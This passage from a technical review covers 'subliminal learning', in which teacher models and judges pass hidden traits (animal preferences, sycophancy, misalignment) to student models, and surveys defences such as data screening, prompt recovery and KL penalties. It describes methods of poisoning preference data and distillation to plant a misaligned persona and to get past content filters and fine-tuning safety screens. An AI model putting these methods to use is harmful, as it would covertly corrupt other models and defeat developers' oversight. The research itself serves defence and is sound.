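where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $k_i$ is positive, making list $y_i$ more likely also makes "elephant" more likely relative to "tiger". Without selection these pushes cancel on average, as the previous section showed, but the advantages weight them unequally. The gap between the two students therefore depends on whether the judges disagree most about lists with a large positive or negative $k_i$. Kim and Choi measured this alignment before training, and it predicted transfer moderately well, with a correlation of 0.49 across 35 combinations.

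In the transfer stage, these pushes accumulate over the 80 steps. The student's lists and gradients change as it trains, so the initial alignment can disappear or reverse, and a new one can form. This limits what we can predict from a check before training.

At the final stage, behaviour, the shift mostly did not reach the student's answers. The researchers sampled answers in twelve combinations, and the student's choice of animal moved towards the judge's in only two, by less than one percentage point on the same half-difference measure. Neither result remains significant after correcting for the number of tests. One obstacle is that a model handles "Sloth", "sloth" and "sloths" as different tokens, and training may not raise the probability of the form the student would use in its answer.

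Transfer depended heavily on the judge's relation to the student. When Kim and Choi used judges from the other model family, the animal still affected the scores but favoured different lists, and no combination showed significant transfer. Nor did any of 16 combinations with 8-billion-parameter judges, including those from the student's own family. Even when the judge was built on the student's own model, changing the random seed of its fine-tuning could change the transfer. A judge's stated preferences are therefore a poor guide to what its scores will pass on.

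The researchers repeated the experiment with judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers. Four of twelve combinations showed significant transfer in the judge's direction, and two showed significant transfer in the opposite direction. The Qwen student became more likely to describe its own style as harsh after a judge that preferred harshness had scored its lists of invented words, but its multiple-choice answers changed by at most one percentage point. The experiment shows that traits can pass through a judge in small models, but it gives little reason to expect a large change in behaviour.

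### How this differs from an ordinary score

RLHF developers typically ask a judge to rate each answer from one to ten, or use a reward model, rather than using the judge's log-likelihood as the reward. Ratings and reward models measure quality, though imperfectly, whereas log-likelihood measures how likely the judge would be to write the same text. When the judge is built from the student's own model, its log-likelihood is nearly the same as the student's. Kim and Choi found correlations between the two of 0.98 and 1.00 for their two kinds of judge.

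Log-likelihood is also far more precise than a ten-point scale. The judge's animal accounted for only 0.4% to 4% of its effect on the scores, which rounding to ten points could easily erase. If a judge gives all eight answers a 7, their order is lost. The order matters because replacing the log-likelihoods with fixed ranks from worst to best did not detectably change the transfer. A reward model avoids this rounding because its scores are continuous, but it learns to score from preference labels, so a trait would have to enter through those labels or through the model it was built from.

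In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) compared a precise judge with a more ordinary one. A neutral Qwen2.5-7B student wrote five number lists per prompt. A second copy of Qwen computed how much an animal-loving prompt raised the log-likelihood of each list, and the researchers labelled the list with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected. They trained one student on these labels and another on the reversed labels.

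For cats, the gap between the two students' preferences for the target animal was about eleven times as large with DPO as with SFT, and for lions it was six times as large. Both methods had little effect for pandas. The researchers describe their labels as carrying one bit per comparison, but choosing both the best and the worst of five lists can convey up to $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits. That is still much less than the text of a list conveys.

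The effect became unreliable when the judge chose between two lists by answering a question, as an ordinary judge would. The test compared a student trained on the normal labels with one trained on reversed labels. With a prompted judge, the first student favoured the target animal more than the second on 0% of test questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. Successful transfer would have given figures above 50%. Judges fine-tuned to love the animal gave better results for lions and pandas but not for cats. These results suggest that ordinary judgements carry much less of a hidden trait than log-likelihoods do, but the researchers call them preliminary.

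### Existing preference pairs can carry a trait

A biased model can also pass on a trait by choosing which existing preference pairs to keep. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, describe a method called logit-linear selection. It starts with an ordinary preference dataset, in which each prompt $p$ has a preferred response $r^+$ and a rejected response $r^-$. For a system prompt $s$ that describes the target trait, each pair receives the score

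$$\Delta(s) = \log\frac{P(r^+\mid p,s)}{P(r^-\mid p,s)} - \log\frac{P(r^+\mid p)}{P(r^-\mid p)}.$$

A pair scores high if adding the system prompt makes the model favour the preferred response more strongly. The researchers keep the highest-scoring pairs and train a student on them without the system prompt.

In one experiment, researchers used a system prompt to tell the selecting model to respond in Spanish. The dataset contained no Spanish, yet the student trained on the selected pairs answered in Spanish. The method also produced animal preferences and a misaligned persona. The researchers first removed examples directly related to the target behaviour, according to Syla and Li's notes (2026) on a lecture by one of them.

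The explanation rests on an approximation. If $\phi(s)$ is a vector for the system prompt and $\psi(p,r)$ a vector for a prompt and response, then

$$\log P(r\mid p,s) \approx \langle \psi(p,r),\,\phi(s)\rangle.$$

About 10,000 dimensions capture much of a real model's behaviour in this form. Each trait corresponds to a direction, $\phi(s)-\phi(\varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ is the empty system prompt, and almost any pair of responses points slightly towards or away from it. Selecting pairs that point towards it makes these small pushes add up. In an invented example, the average push per pair is 0.02, with a standard deviation of 1, so nobody could recognise the trait in a single pair. Over 25,000 pairs, the total push is 500, with a standard deviation of only about 158.

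The selected pairs can affect students from other model families, unlike Kim and Choi's scores. Syla and Li attribute this to different models having similar vectors for the same prompts and responses. Another likely reason is that ordinary text passes traits between families more easily than number lists do. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used the method to select parts of Tulu 2.5, a public preference dataset, that made students sycophantic or misaligned. The effect again appeared in different student models.

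With number lists, low LoRA ranks made transfer easier. But when the student learns from selected pairs by DPO, transfer grows with rank, according to Feng's forum post *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* (2026). Avoiding low-rank LoRA may therefore reduce leakage from SFT data but increase it from preference data.

An experimenter is unlikely to use logit-linear selection by accident, because it requires comparing the same model with and without a trait prompt. A weaker version of the same operation is to keep only the pairs on which a biased judge agrees with the original labels. Preference data can also carry a trait without any such selection. For example, Olmo 3's Qwen pairs made the model give up correct answers more often.

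### Judges that favour related students

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained student models on data written by several large models, then used the same large models as judges. Each judge tended to favour the students trained on data it had written. The paper distinguishes three relationships between the judge and the model that wrote the data: they can be the same model, one can descend from the other, or they can belong to the same family.

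This bias distorts evaluation as well as training. Suppose an experimenter warm-starts a model on GPT-4o's answers, then uses GPT-4o to select rollouts and to grade the finished model. During training, the judge may select the rollouts that sound most like GPT-4o, which strengthens whatever traits the warm start passed on. In the final test, it may rate the model as improved because the model resembles GPT-4o. Replacing only the final judge would correct the measurement but leave the trait in the model, and replacing only the training judge would leave the measurement biased.

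In Kim and Choi's experiments, only judges built from the student's own model detectably passed on a hidden trait. Research on preference leakage suggests that a judge related to the teacher may also reward a trait the student inherited from that teacher. The safest training judge is therefore one that is unrelated to the teacher and not built from the student's model, with a different model or people grading the results. A judge from an unrelated family can still have an open preference for flattery, and any student can learn to flatter from its scores.

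### Three training channels compared

On-policy distillation gives the student more information than a score for each answer, because the teacher supplies a probability for every token. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, compared this with SFT on the teacher's text and with off-policy distillation, in which the student matches the teacher's full probabilities on text that the teacher wrote. Their on-policy loss is

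$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_S}\Big[\sum_i \log\pi_S(y_i\mid y_{<i}) - \log\pi_T(y_i\mid y_{<i})\Big],$$

where $\pi_S$ is the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher. The student lowers the loss by writing tokens that the teacher considers likely.

The researchers made each teacher misaligned by training it on harmful responses to one kind of request in one field, such as medical advice. The student started as a copy of the teacher's original model, without the harmful training, and learned from the teacher on harmless prompts. For the two off-policy methods, a filter removed any misaligned text the teacher had written. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B students gave coherent but misaligned answers after this training. The original model gave such answers 6.7% of the time, and the teachers did so 83.3% of the time.

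| Method | Writer of the text | Information from the teacher | After general prompts | After maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Teacher | The text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Off-policy distillation | Teacher | All token probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Probabilities of the tokens written | 67.2% | 24.5% |

On general prompts, on-policy distillation passed on more misalignment than SFT did, even though the student wrote its own training text. On maths problems, the two passed on about the same amount. Every method passed on less misalignment with maths problems, although the students trained on 7,500 of them per epoch, compared with 1,200 examples from general prompts.

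Askin and colleagues found that the teacher's probabilities for harmless text were enough to pass on misalignment in on-policy distillation. To test whether distillation worked by reinforcing misaligned answers that the student occasionally wrote, they deleted such answers before each update, keeping 80% to 85% of the samples, and the students became just as misaligned as without this filtering.

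A further experiment separated the teacher's text from its probabilities. Students trained to match a misaligned teacher's probabilities on a maths dataset's reference solutions, which the teacher had not written, still gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time. The teacher supplying the probabilities also determined where the misalignment appeared. When a Qwen teacher misaligned on medical tutoring supplied them, the student's average misalignment rate was 52.8% after training on that teacher's text and 51.7% after training on text from a model misaligned on sports summaries. When the sports model supplied the probabilities, the rates for the same two sets of text were 12.8% and 16.4%.

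The same channels can also remove a trait. When the researchers trained misaligned students with an aligned teacher, all three methods brought misalignment close to its original level. An experimenter who discovers a bad trait after distillation may therefore be able to train it out with a better teacher, without finding the examples that caused it.

In these experiments the teacher and student shared a base, but on-policy distillation can also pass a preference to a student with a different base, as the results for Pythia, OLMo and Qwen showed. Tang and colleagues found that with this method a few hundred distinct samples, each used several times, gave about 90% of the transfer from 20,000 samples. Repetition helps much less in SFT, where the data contain sampling errors that the teacher's full probabilities do not.

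Some developers save memory by keeping only the teacher's most likely tokens at each position. Tang and colleagues found that this could increase the transfer, which peaked when they kept between 5 and 30 tokens. A teacher that preferred bears ranked bear-related tokens among its ten most likely more than a hundred times as often as the original model did. Removing animal names from the loss almost stopped the transfer between two different Pythia models, but some transfer remained when the teacher and student shared a base model. It may have come from related words that the researchers did not remove.

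On-policy training stops the student from copying another model's sentences. How well it protects against traits depends on the training signal that replaces those sentences. A teacher's token probabilities can pass on as much as its text, while one likelihood score per answer had a barely detectable effect in Kim and Choi's small models. An automatic check of the final answer carries no information about any model's preferences, although it can still reward cheating or careless reasoning.

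### Restarting the policy in iterated RLHF

Developers often run RLHF in rounds. In each round, they collect comparisons of the latest policy's answers, fit a new reward model and train again, starting from either the latest policy or the original one.

Restarting from the original model helps more in RLHF than in expert iteration, where the original model must copy the latest model's answers and can relearn its traits from them. In RLHF, the restarted policy writes its own answers, and earlier rounds affect it only through the reward model. Suppose again that a judge multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.25 per round. If each round continues from the latest policy and uses it as the reference for the KL penalty, flattery rises from 5% to 14% in five rounds. If each round instead restarts from the original policy with the same judge, flattery rises only from 5% to 6.2% in each round. Continuing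 from the latest weights but keeping the original model as the reference has the same optimum as restarting, although a short run may not reach it.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared ways of initialising the policy at the start of each round. Overoptimisation means that a policy's reward keeps rising while the quality of its answers falls, because it has learned to exploit errors in the reward model. They found that restarting from the original policy was most dependable, but it limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that carried over weights from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. A restart can therefore discard one kind of trait, a habit that exploits a reward model's errors, though the study did not measure hidden traits.

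Magistrali and colleagues ran a second round of training that continued from the latest policy instead of restarting. With SFT, the gap between students trained on normal and reversed labels grew for all three animals, from 2.3 to 3.7 for lions on the researchers' scale. With DPO, the gap shrank for all three, from 13.2 to 9.6 for lions. Continuing therefore does not always strengthen a hidden preference, and the researchers do not explain why the two methods differed.

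An experimenter can also help find the source of a trait by training the original policy again with the final reward model and comparing the result with the policy from the last round. If the trait comes back, the reward model is enough to produce it, and the experimenter should examine the judge and the preference data. If it does not, the trait probably depended on the weights or rewards of earlier rounds.

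## Safeguards that change the data: paraphrasing, mixing and screening

In the Gemini experiments, replacing a teacher's responses removed two traits, but only after the team had worked out which prompts mattered. An experimenter can instead keep the teacher's data and try to make it safer by paraphrasing it, mixing in data from other sources, or screening it for hidden traits before training.

### Paraphrasing by the biased model

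Paraphrasing should remove a trait that depends on the teacher's exact wording, but a biased paraphraser could add its own preference through the words it chooses. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested whether word choice alone could carry a preference. They told GPT-4.1 nano in its system prompt to love one animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. They kept only paraphrases that a judge scored above 0.95 for faithfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and deleted any that contained words related to the animal, such as "ocean" and "swim" for dolphins.

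The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these paraphrases. They fine-tuned a control copy on paraphrases that the same model had written without the animal prompt. For two animals, they repeated the experiment with sentences hostile to the animal, such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures." The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the first copy named the animal as its favourite than the control did.

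| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Hostile sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 | 18.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 | 12.8 |
| Owl | 3.6 (not significant) | Not tested |
| Elephant | 2.6 | Not tested |
| Wolf | 2.1 | Not tested |

Frequent mentions of dolphins do not explain the result. After training on the control model's paraphrases of the hostile sentences, the student chose dolphins 34.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% before training, a difference that could be due to chance. The dolphin-loving model occasionally softened a hostile sentence, such as by changing dolphins "competing violently for mates" to dolphins "passionately vying" for them. A second judge and a manual check found such changes in only 0.3% of the accepted dolphin paraphrases.

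The experiment covers only one model, which was both teacher and student, and only two of the five preferences transferred strongly. It is still a good reason not to let a suspect model clean its own data, and it shows that choosing the content carefully is not enough if a biased model then writes the wording.

### Paraphrasing by another model, or of the prompts only

A paraphraser without the trait should do better, because its own word choices replace the teacher's, but the evidence is mixed. Rewriting Claude's answers in broken English greatly reduced the students' tendency to identify as Claude, though less so in one model. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), having a different model paraphrase every response in a deliberately biased dataset did not reliably prevent transfer.

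This is probably because a faithful paraphrase keeps the content. If a teacher's preferences affect which examples it picks or which facts it leaves out, those choices survive rewording. Lists of numbers cannot be reworded. The paraphraser is also a second teacher, so the student may pick up its traits instead.

Paraphrasing responses can also reduce their quality. In the experiment by Gisler and colleagues, even the model without an animal prompt turned "Seams unravel" into "Tensions come apart", and the first judge accepted it. The second judge rejected about 2% of the paraphrases that the first had passed. In a worked maths solution or a program, a similar error could make a correct answer wrong. Strict checking reduces such errors but leaves less data. The first judge rejected about 15% of the paraphrases of unrelated sentences and about half of those of hostile sentences.

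Paraphrasing only the prompts avoids this problem, because the responses stay as the teacher wrote them. The aim is for the student to train on prompts worded differently from those the teacher answered. According to Gisler and colleagues, Simon Schrodi and colleagues found that paraphrasing the prompts reduced transfer.

Later tests on maths solutions were less encouraging. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) used five open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each teacher solved school maths problems under a system prompt telling it to love an animal. The researchers kept the problems and solutions but replaced the standard answer-formatting instructions with one of 5,184 rewordings by GPT-5. The student still acquired the preference in many combinations of model and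 animal, and the rewording did not reliably produce both a weaker preference and good maths accuracy.

The two findings may differ because Yanagisawa and colleagues left the maths problems themselves unchanged, so most of each prompt still matched. Either way, rewording prompts is easy enough to add to another safeguard but too unreliable to use alone.

### Mixing data from several teachers

If only one of several teachers has a trait, most of the data come from models without it. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports Schrodi and colleagues' finding that taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher nearly eliminated subliminal transfer. Teachers with different biases should weaken each other's traits in a similar way, since numbers from a cat-loving teacher don't carry a preference for owls. Mixing doesn't protect against a trait that all the teachers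 share; for example, three chatbots that all flatter their users would still produce a flattering dataset.

Dilution seems to work less well when the data are ordinary answers. In the Gemini experiments, doubt about the date rose steadily with the share of Gemini's responses, so replacing a random quarter of them would have removed only part of the trait. Ordinary answers can carry a stronger signal than the numbers in the owl experiments, where the signal is faint enough that a modest amount of clean data may mask it.

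How mixing affects task performance depends on where the other data comes from. The student may learn the task less well from a weaker teacher's solutions. De la Fuente and Conmy found that examples written by the student itself can protect its existing abilities. Clarke and colleagues measured only the unwanted behaviour, so their results do not show whether mixing affected the student's task performance.

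### How clean data can strengthen a hidden effect

In experiments by Clarke and colleagues, adding clean data caused a trait to transfer instead of blocking it. They instructed a Qwen3-8B teacher to answer in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student trained only on these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added clean lists, which the original model had written for users with other names or no name. A student trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for equally long on the German teacher's lists alone still produced no German, so the extra training was not the cause.

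Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model, which divides an effect among its possible causes. Every example from the German teacher is a number-list task and also mentions Michael, so these examples alone cannot determine which feature goes with the teacher's unusual numbers. Training favours the smallest change that fits the data, and linking the trait to the task takes a smaller change than linking it to the name, because the task is far more prominent. The student therefore learns something close to "behave like this teacher when writing number lists", and the trait does not appear when it answers an ordinary question.

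The clean lists show the same kind of task without the trait, which counts against this explanation and makes the name the better one. The trait then appears when an ordinary question mentions Michael. Unrelated data should not have this effect, because it does not show what the task looks like without the trait. When the researchers replaced all the clean lists with general instruction data, the rate of German answers did fall to zero.

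Removing the names from all the data also reduced the rate to zero in all nine settings the researchers tried. This suggests how their results can be consistent with those of Schrodi and colleagues. Clean data dilute the trait if nothing in the prompts distinguishes the two sources, but otherwise they can teach the student when to show it.

Clarke and colleagues also found this effect with examples of cheating on tasks, each under a system prompt that asked for a solution that would merely pass grading. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that system prompt, up from 4.3% before training. Adding clean examples under an ordinary prompt raised the rate to 15.7%. The rate under the ordinary prompt barely changed.

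An experimenter could create these conditions by accident, since datasets from different teachers often have different system prompts, templates or subjects. Clarke and colleagues point to distilling several specialists into one student, where a specialist's field could act as the marker and the student might show that specialist's trait only in that field. They suggest removing or standardising features that identify the source before mixing, but have not tested this. It is sensible to test the finished student with prompts and subjects from each source, not just neutral questions. Testing a separate student trained on each dataset is not enough, because the German teacher's lists looked harmless in such a test.

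The evidence comes mainly from two small language models and from datasets that the researchers built to show the effect. Clarke and colleagues call the regression model a simplified hypothesis, and it does not explain why a large enough set of biased examples can pass on the trait without any clean data, as happened with Gemma.

### What content filters miss

Filters work well when the source of a trait is narrow and visible, as with the risky financial advice that Rosser and Lee removed. They are much weaker against data designed to evade them. Deliberately poisoned data survived every data-level defence that Draganov and colleagues tried, across several model families. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* that harmless-looking data could also pass the safety screens of OpenAI's fine-tuning service and teach a model harmful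 behaviour.

One reply is that the filters may have missed indirect hints, which could also explain Conmy's transfer between model families. Gisler and colleagues make this point about an earlier version of Draganov and colleagues' work, in which associations with the trait remained in the text after filtering.

The reply is less convincing for the paraphrasing experiment, where the researchers fixed the content in advance. Even there, the biased teachers used certain words more often. "Countless" appeared 24 times in the eagle-loving model's paraphrases and once in the control model's. Gisler and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out subtle differences in meaning. But a filter would have to detect the link between "countless" and eagles, and remove the word without removing much else.

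One suggested safeguard is to track where the data came from and test the model that wrote it. Testing the model is often easier than searching the data, because a model with a preference for eagles will usually name them when asked for its favourite animal. But such a test finds only traits that someone thinks to ask about.

### Predicting a dataset's effect without training

Other methods use the student model to look for traits. *From Data to Behavior* runs the student over the dataset before fine-tuning and averages its internal activations. It then adds this average, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the model's activations while the model answers test questions. If the answers shift towards a trait, such as a preference for pandas, the method predicts that fine-tuning on the data would cause the same shift. This takes about 20% of the GPU time of fine-tuning. The table compares its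 predictions for Qwen3-14B with the results of actually training on four biased datasets, in which keyword searches and GPT-4o had found nothing.

| Target of the bias | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method predicted the right direction for three of the four. For Reagan it greatly underestimated the effect, and for New York it predicted a rise when the preference nearly disappeared. These results overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers tried a range of strengths and reported the best result, and someone who has not yet trained the model cannot tell which strength is best. The method also needs test questions about the suspected trait, and the researchers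 have not tried it on mixtures of normal and biased examples.

Hadley and Gultepe compared the untrained model's average activations on 512 number lists from a steered teacher with those on 512 ordinary lists, but the difference did not reveal the animal. A screen based on activations may therefore catch some biased datasets, but passing it is only weak evidence that a dataset is unbiased.

### Recovering the teacher's prompt

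Hu and colleagues developed a method called SALVE that does not need a suspected trait. It starts from the fact that many biased teachers differ from the original model only in their system prompt. Let $s^*$ be the teacher's hidden prompt and $s$ a guess at it. The average loss of the original model on the teacher's data, when it runs with prompt $s$, is

$$L(s) = \text{constant} + \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,s)\big)\Big].$$

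The second term is zero when the guess is right, so in theory no other prompt predicts the data better. The proof assumes unlimited, unfiltered data, and searching through every possible prompt is impossible. SALVE therefore approximates the answer in three steps:

1. It puts 128 adjustable vectors in the place of the system prompt and trains them to predict the data, while the model's weights stay fixed.
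2. It asks the same model to repeat its system prompt, which turns the vectors into words.
3. It builds the text one sentence at a time, keeping the versions that best predict the data.

Hu and colleagues tested SALVE on number lists from Qwen2.5-7B teachers with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls. SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. LARGO, an earlier method that also turns trained vectors into words, succeeded in 17, while seven other prompt-search methods failed every time. One recovered prompt described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". On average, SALVE's prompts closed about three-quarters of the gap in loss between Qwen's default prompt and the true one.

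SALVE also recovered the preferred animal from number lists that barely changed Llama students during ordinary LoRA training. The students did acquire preferences when the researchers added 16 random tokens to the system prompt, or trained only the matrix that turns tokens into vectors. A dataset that doesn't transfer a trait in a trial run may therefore still transfer it under a different training method.

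SALVE also works on preference data. Hu and colleagues used it on pairs that a biased model had selected to encourage flattery or misalignment. For almost all of the five student models, at least one of three runs produced a prompt from which another model could work out the trait. On randomly chosen pairs, SALVE almost always returned generic prompts, which suggests that false alarms are rare.

Screening of this kind takes computing time but doesn't reduce task performance, because it leaves the data unchanged. Its main weakness is that it was tested only on datasets built to contain a trait, mostly from a single trait prompt. A teacher that acquired many habits through ordinary training has no such prompt, so SALVE may recover only the most prominent habit. The recovered prompts can also contain spurious content, such as a warning about carbs in a prompt about flattery.

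### Comparing several trial runs

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, look for the trait in the student's weights instead. Their method, STIFLE, needs trial training runs, so it is slower than screening the data alone. One teacher writes datasets for several tasks, and the experimenter fine-tunes a separate copy of the student on each. Every copy should acquire the teacher's trait to a similar degree but learn skills specific to its task. The method therefore looks for a weight change that is consistent across the copies.

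Let $\bar\Delta$ be the average weight change and $S$ the covariance matrix of the changes across tasks. The estimated direction of the trait is

$$\hat u \propto S^{-1}\bar\Delta.$$

If the trait and the skills vary independently, this amounts to dividing the average change in each direction by the variance of that change. In an invented example, the trait averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a skill averages 10 with a standard deviation of 5. The skill's average is ten times the trait's, but after the division the trait scores 1/0.1² = 100 and the skill scores 10/5² = 0.4.

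Egan and colleagues used ten tasks, including number lists, maths problems and news summaries, with teachers that preferred particular animals. They estimated the direction from nine tasks and subtracted it from the student trained on the tenth. At the right strength, this eliminated the preference with almost no loss in task performance. When they subtracted far too much, the preference returned, performance fell sharply, and the student began to mention the animal in answers to questions such as "What is the capital of France?" An experimenter who doesn't know the trait can use this exaggeration to identify it.

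STIFLE always returns a direction, even when there is no trait. The most consistent change could be a harmless one, such as a preferred answer format, so someone still has to interpret the direction. The experiments used only one model, with LoRA at rank 8. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a simpler check, which looks after training for words that have become more likely. This can reveal an unknown trait that consists of favouring particular words, but the paper gives no way to tell beforehand whether a trait is of that kind.

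Traits that appear only in certain contexts may be harder to find with STIFLE, because it relies on the trait affecting every task in much the same way. Egan and colleagues have not yet tested it on such traits, including the one that clean data produced in the German experiment.

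## Safeguards that change the training: KL penalties and inoculation prompts

An experimenter can also keep the teacher's data as it is and change how the student learns from it. These methods differ in how much the experimenter must know about the unwanted trait.

| Method | Change to the training | What the experimenter must know |
|---|---|---|
| Liminal training | Penalises early movement away from the student's original model | Nothing about the trait |
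| Layer freezing | Trains only some of the network's layers | Nothing about the trait |
| STIFLE | Subtracts the weight change that students of different tasks have in common | Nothing beforehand, but must recognise the trait afterwards |
| Inoculation prompting | Adds an instruction that asks for the trait | A precise description of the trait |
| Corridor regularization | Limits movement in the trait's direction | The trait, plus questions with answers that do and don't show it |

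Researchers have tested these methods against hidden traits only in models of at most 8 billion parameters, and mostly on animal preferences. A method that stops a student model from naming owls as its favorite animal may work less well against flattery, which can affect many kinds of answers.

### Liminal training

Yanagisawa and colleagues add a KL penalty that is strongest at the start of training. Let $p_0$ be the original model's next-token distribution on the teacher's text and $p$ the student's. The loss is

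$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0\,\|\,p).$$

The weight $\lambda$ is 1 during the first of three epochs (passes through the data), then falls steadily to zero by the end of the third. RLHF often uses a similar penalty, but measures it on the student's own answers. The penalty requires an extra run of the original model at each training step. With LoRA, this doesn't require a second copy of the weights, because switching off the added matrices recovers the original model.

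A short calculation shows what the penalty does. Let $q$ be the teacher's distribution, and leave out a temperature setting that the researchers use to soften both distributions in the penalty. The part of the loss that depends on the student is then $-\sum_z \big(q(z)+\lambda p_0(z)\big)\log p(z)$, which is smallest when

$$p = \frac{q+\lambda p_0}{1+\lambda}.$$

At $\lambda=1$, the student's target is halfway between the teacher and the original model. In an invented example, if the original model writes a certain digit 10% of the time and an owl-loving teacher writes it 12% of the time, the target is 11%. The effect is much like training on an equal mix of the teacher's data and the original model's. Once $\lambda$ reaches zero, the target is the teacher's distribution again, including the trait, so a student that trained for long enough after that point could still acquire it.

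The main experiments used the same five models as the test of reworded prompts. Each student again learned from an animal-loving copy of its own original model. The training data were either 7,500 number lists or up to 1,024 correct solutions to school maths problems. The table shows the average change in the probability of naming the teacher's animal, and the change in maths accuracy, both in percentage points.

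| Student | Animal, number lists: ordinary | Liminal | Animal, maths solutions: ordinary | Liminal | Maths accuracy: ordinary | Liminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 28.7 | 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.4 | 0.1 | 1.0 | −0.1 | 14.9 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 12.5 | 13.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 34.8 | 27.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.2 | 0.5 | 13.3 | 4.1 | 23.9 | 25.4 |
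| Average | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 23.0 | 22.2 |

Increases and decreases cancel out in the averages for number lists, so some individual effects are much larger than the averages. After ordinary training, Qwen2.5-3B named the eagle 51.2 points more often when its teacher favored eagles, but named the elephant 21.5 points less often when its teacher favored elephants. With liminal training, these changes were only +0.1 and +2.6 points.

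Most of the evidence from maths solutions comes from Gemma, since the preference rose by less than a percentage point on average in the other four models. Liminal training can leave much of a strong trait in place. Gemma's probability of naming the wolf rose from 3.1% to 56.6% after ordinary training on a wolf-loving teacher's solutions, compared with 23.2% after liminal training.

The maths results also provide little evidence about learning a new skill from a stronger model. The teacher was the student's own model, so it had no mathematical ability that the student lacked. Much of the gain probably came from learning the required answer format, and some may have come from training only on correct solutions, as in a single round of expert iteration. The penalty might reduce the gain more if the student had to learn unfamiliar mathematics.

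Llama fared worst with liminal training, which reduced its maths gain by 7.3 points even though Llama had hardly acquired the animal preferences in the first place. The small size of its training sets, 77 to 269 solutions per animal, probably doesn't explain the loss. Gemma's were just as small for five of the eight animals, and in all five cases its maths accuracy was higher with the penalty than without it.

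### Why the penalty comes early

Yanagisawa and colleagues compared schedules using a trait visible in the data. They had GPT-4.1 nano solve maths problems in French, trained a student model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on the solutions, and then asked the student ordinary questions in English. The table shows how often the student answered in French, averaged over all of training, and its final maths accuracy. Before training, its maths accuracy was 29.3%, and a language classifier labelled 5.5% of its answers as French, some of them wrongly.

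| Penalty | Answers in French | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| First epoch only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Full in the first epoch, then falling (liminal training) | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| Rising throughout | 4.3% | 41.2% |
| Constant | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| Last epoch only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

Applying the penalty only in the first epoch kept nearly all of the maths gain, and French barely appeared even though the next two epochs had no penalty. With no penalty at all, the student answered in French over 90% of the time within 100 steps. Comparing the average rate of French answers over all of training is somewhat unfair to the late penalty, because the average includes two epochs before that penalty began. But the late penalty also gave much lower maths accuracy, which the researchers measured only at the end of training.

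Early penalties also worked better in experiments with animal preferences on three models. With constant penalties, weakening a very strong one restored maths accuracy first. Weakening it further added little accuracy but kept increasing the animal preference. A moderate constant penalty is therefore a reasonable fallback if the training software can't change the penalty during a run.

The researchers don't know why an early penalty has a lasting effect. Shorter training doesn't explain it, because ordinary training that stopped near the end of the first epoch still transferred the preferences. The first epoch may determine which general habits the student adopts, while later training mostly refines what it has learned. If so, the trait might still return over a much longer run, which these experiments did not test.

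Preferences also rose and fell during training, sometimes sharply, so testing only the final model can miss a trait that was strong earlier. Even training on solutions from a teacher without a favourite animal changed the student's preferences, and initially common preferences fluctuated most. An experimenter should therefore test several checkpoints and compare them with a control student trained on neutral data.

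The evidence doesn't yet extend to harmful traits. Yanagisawa and colleagues tried to transmit misalignment through unrelated data but could not do so reliably, so they had no reliable effect on which to test the penalty. They also didn't measure side effects such as poorer instruction following. Because the penalty keeps the student close to its original model, it can't remove a trait that model already has.

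### Freezing layers

Yanagisawa and colleagues also tried freezing layers in the same five models, using maths solutions, because the early layers may carry a hidden preference. Freezing reduced the preferences only partly, and the more layers they froze, the less the student improved at maths. Liminal training gave a better overall balance between reducing the preferences and improving at maths.

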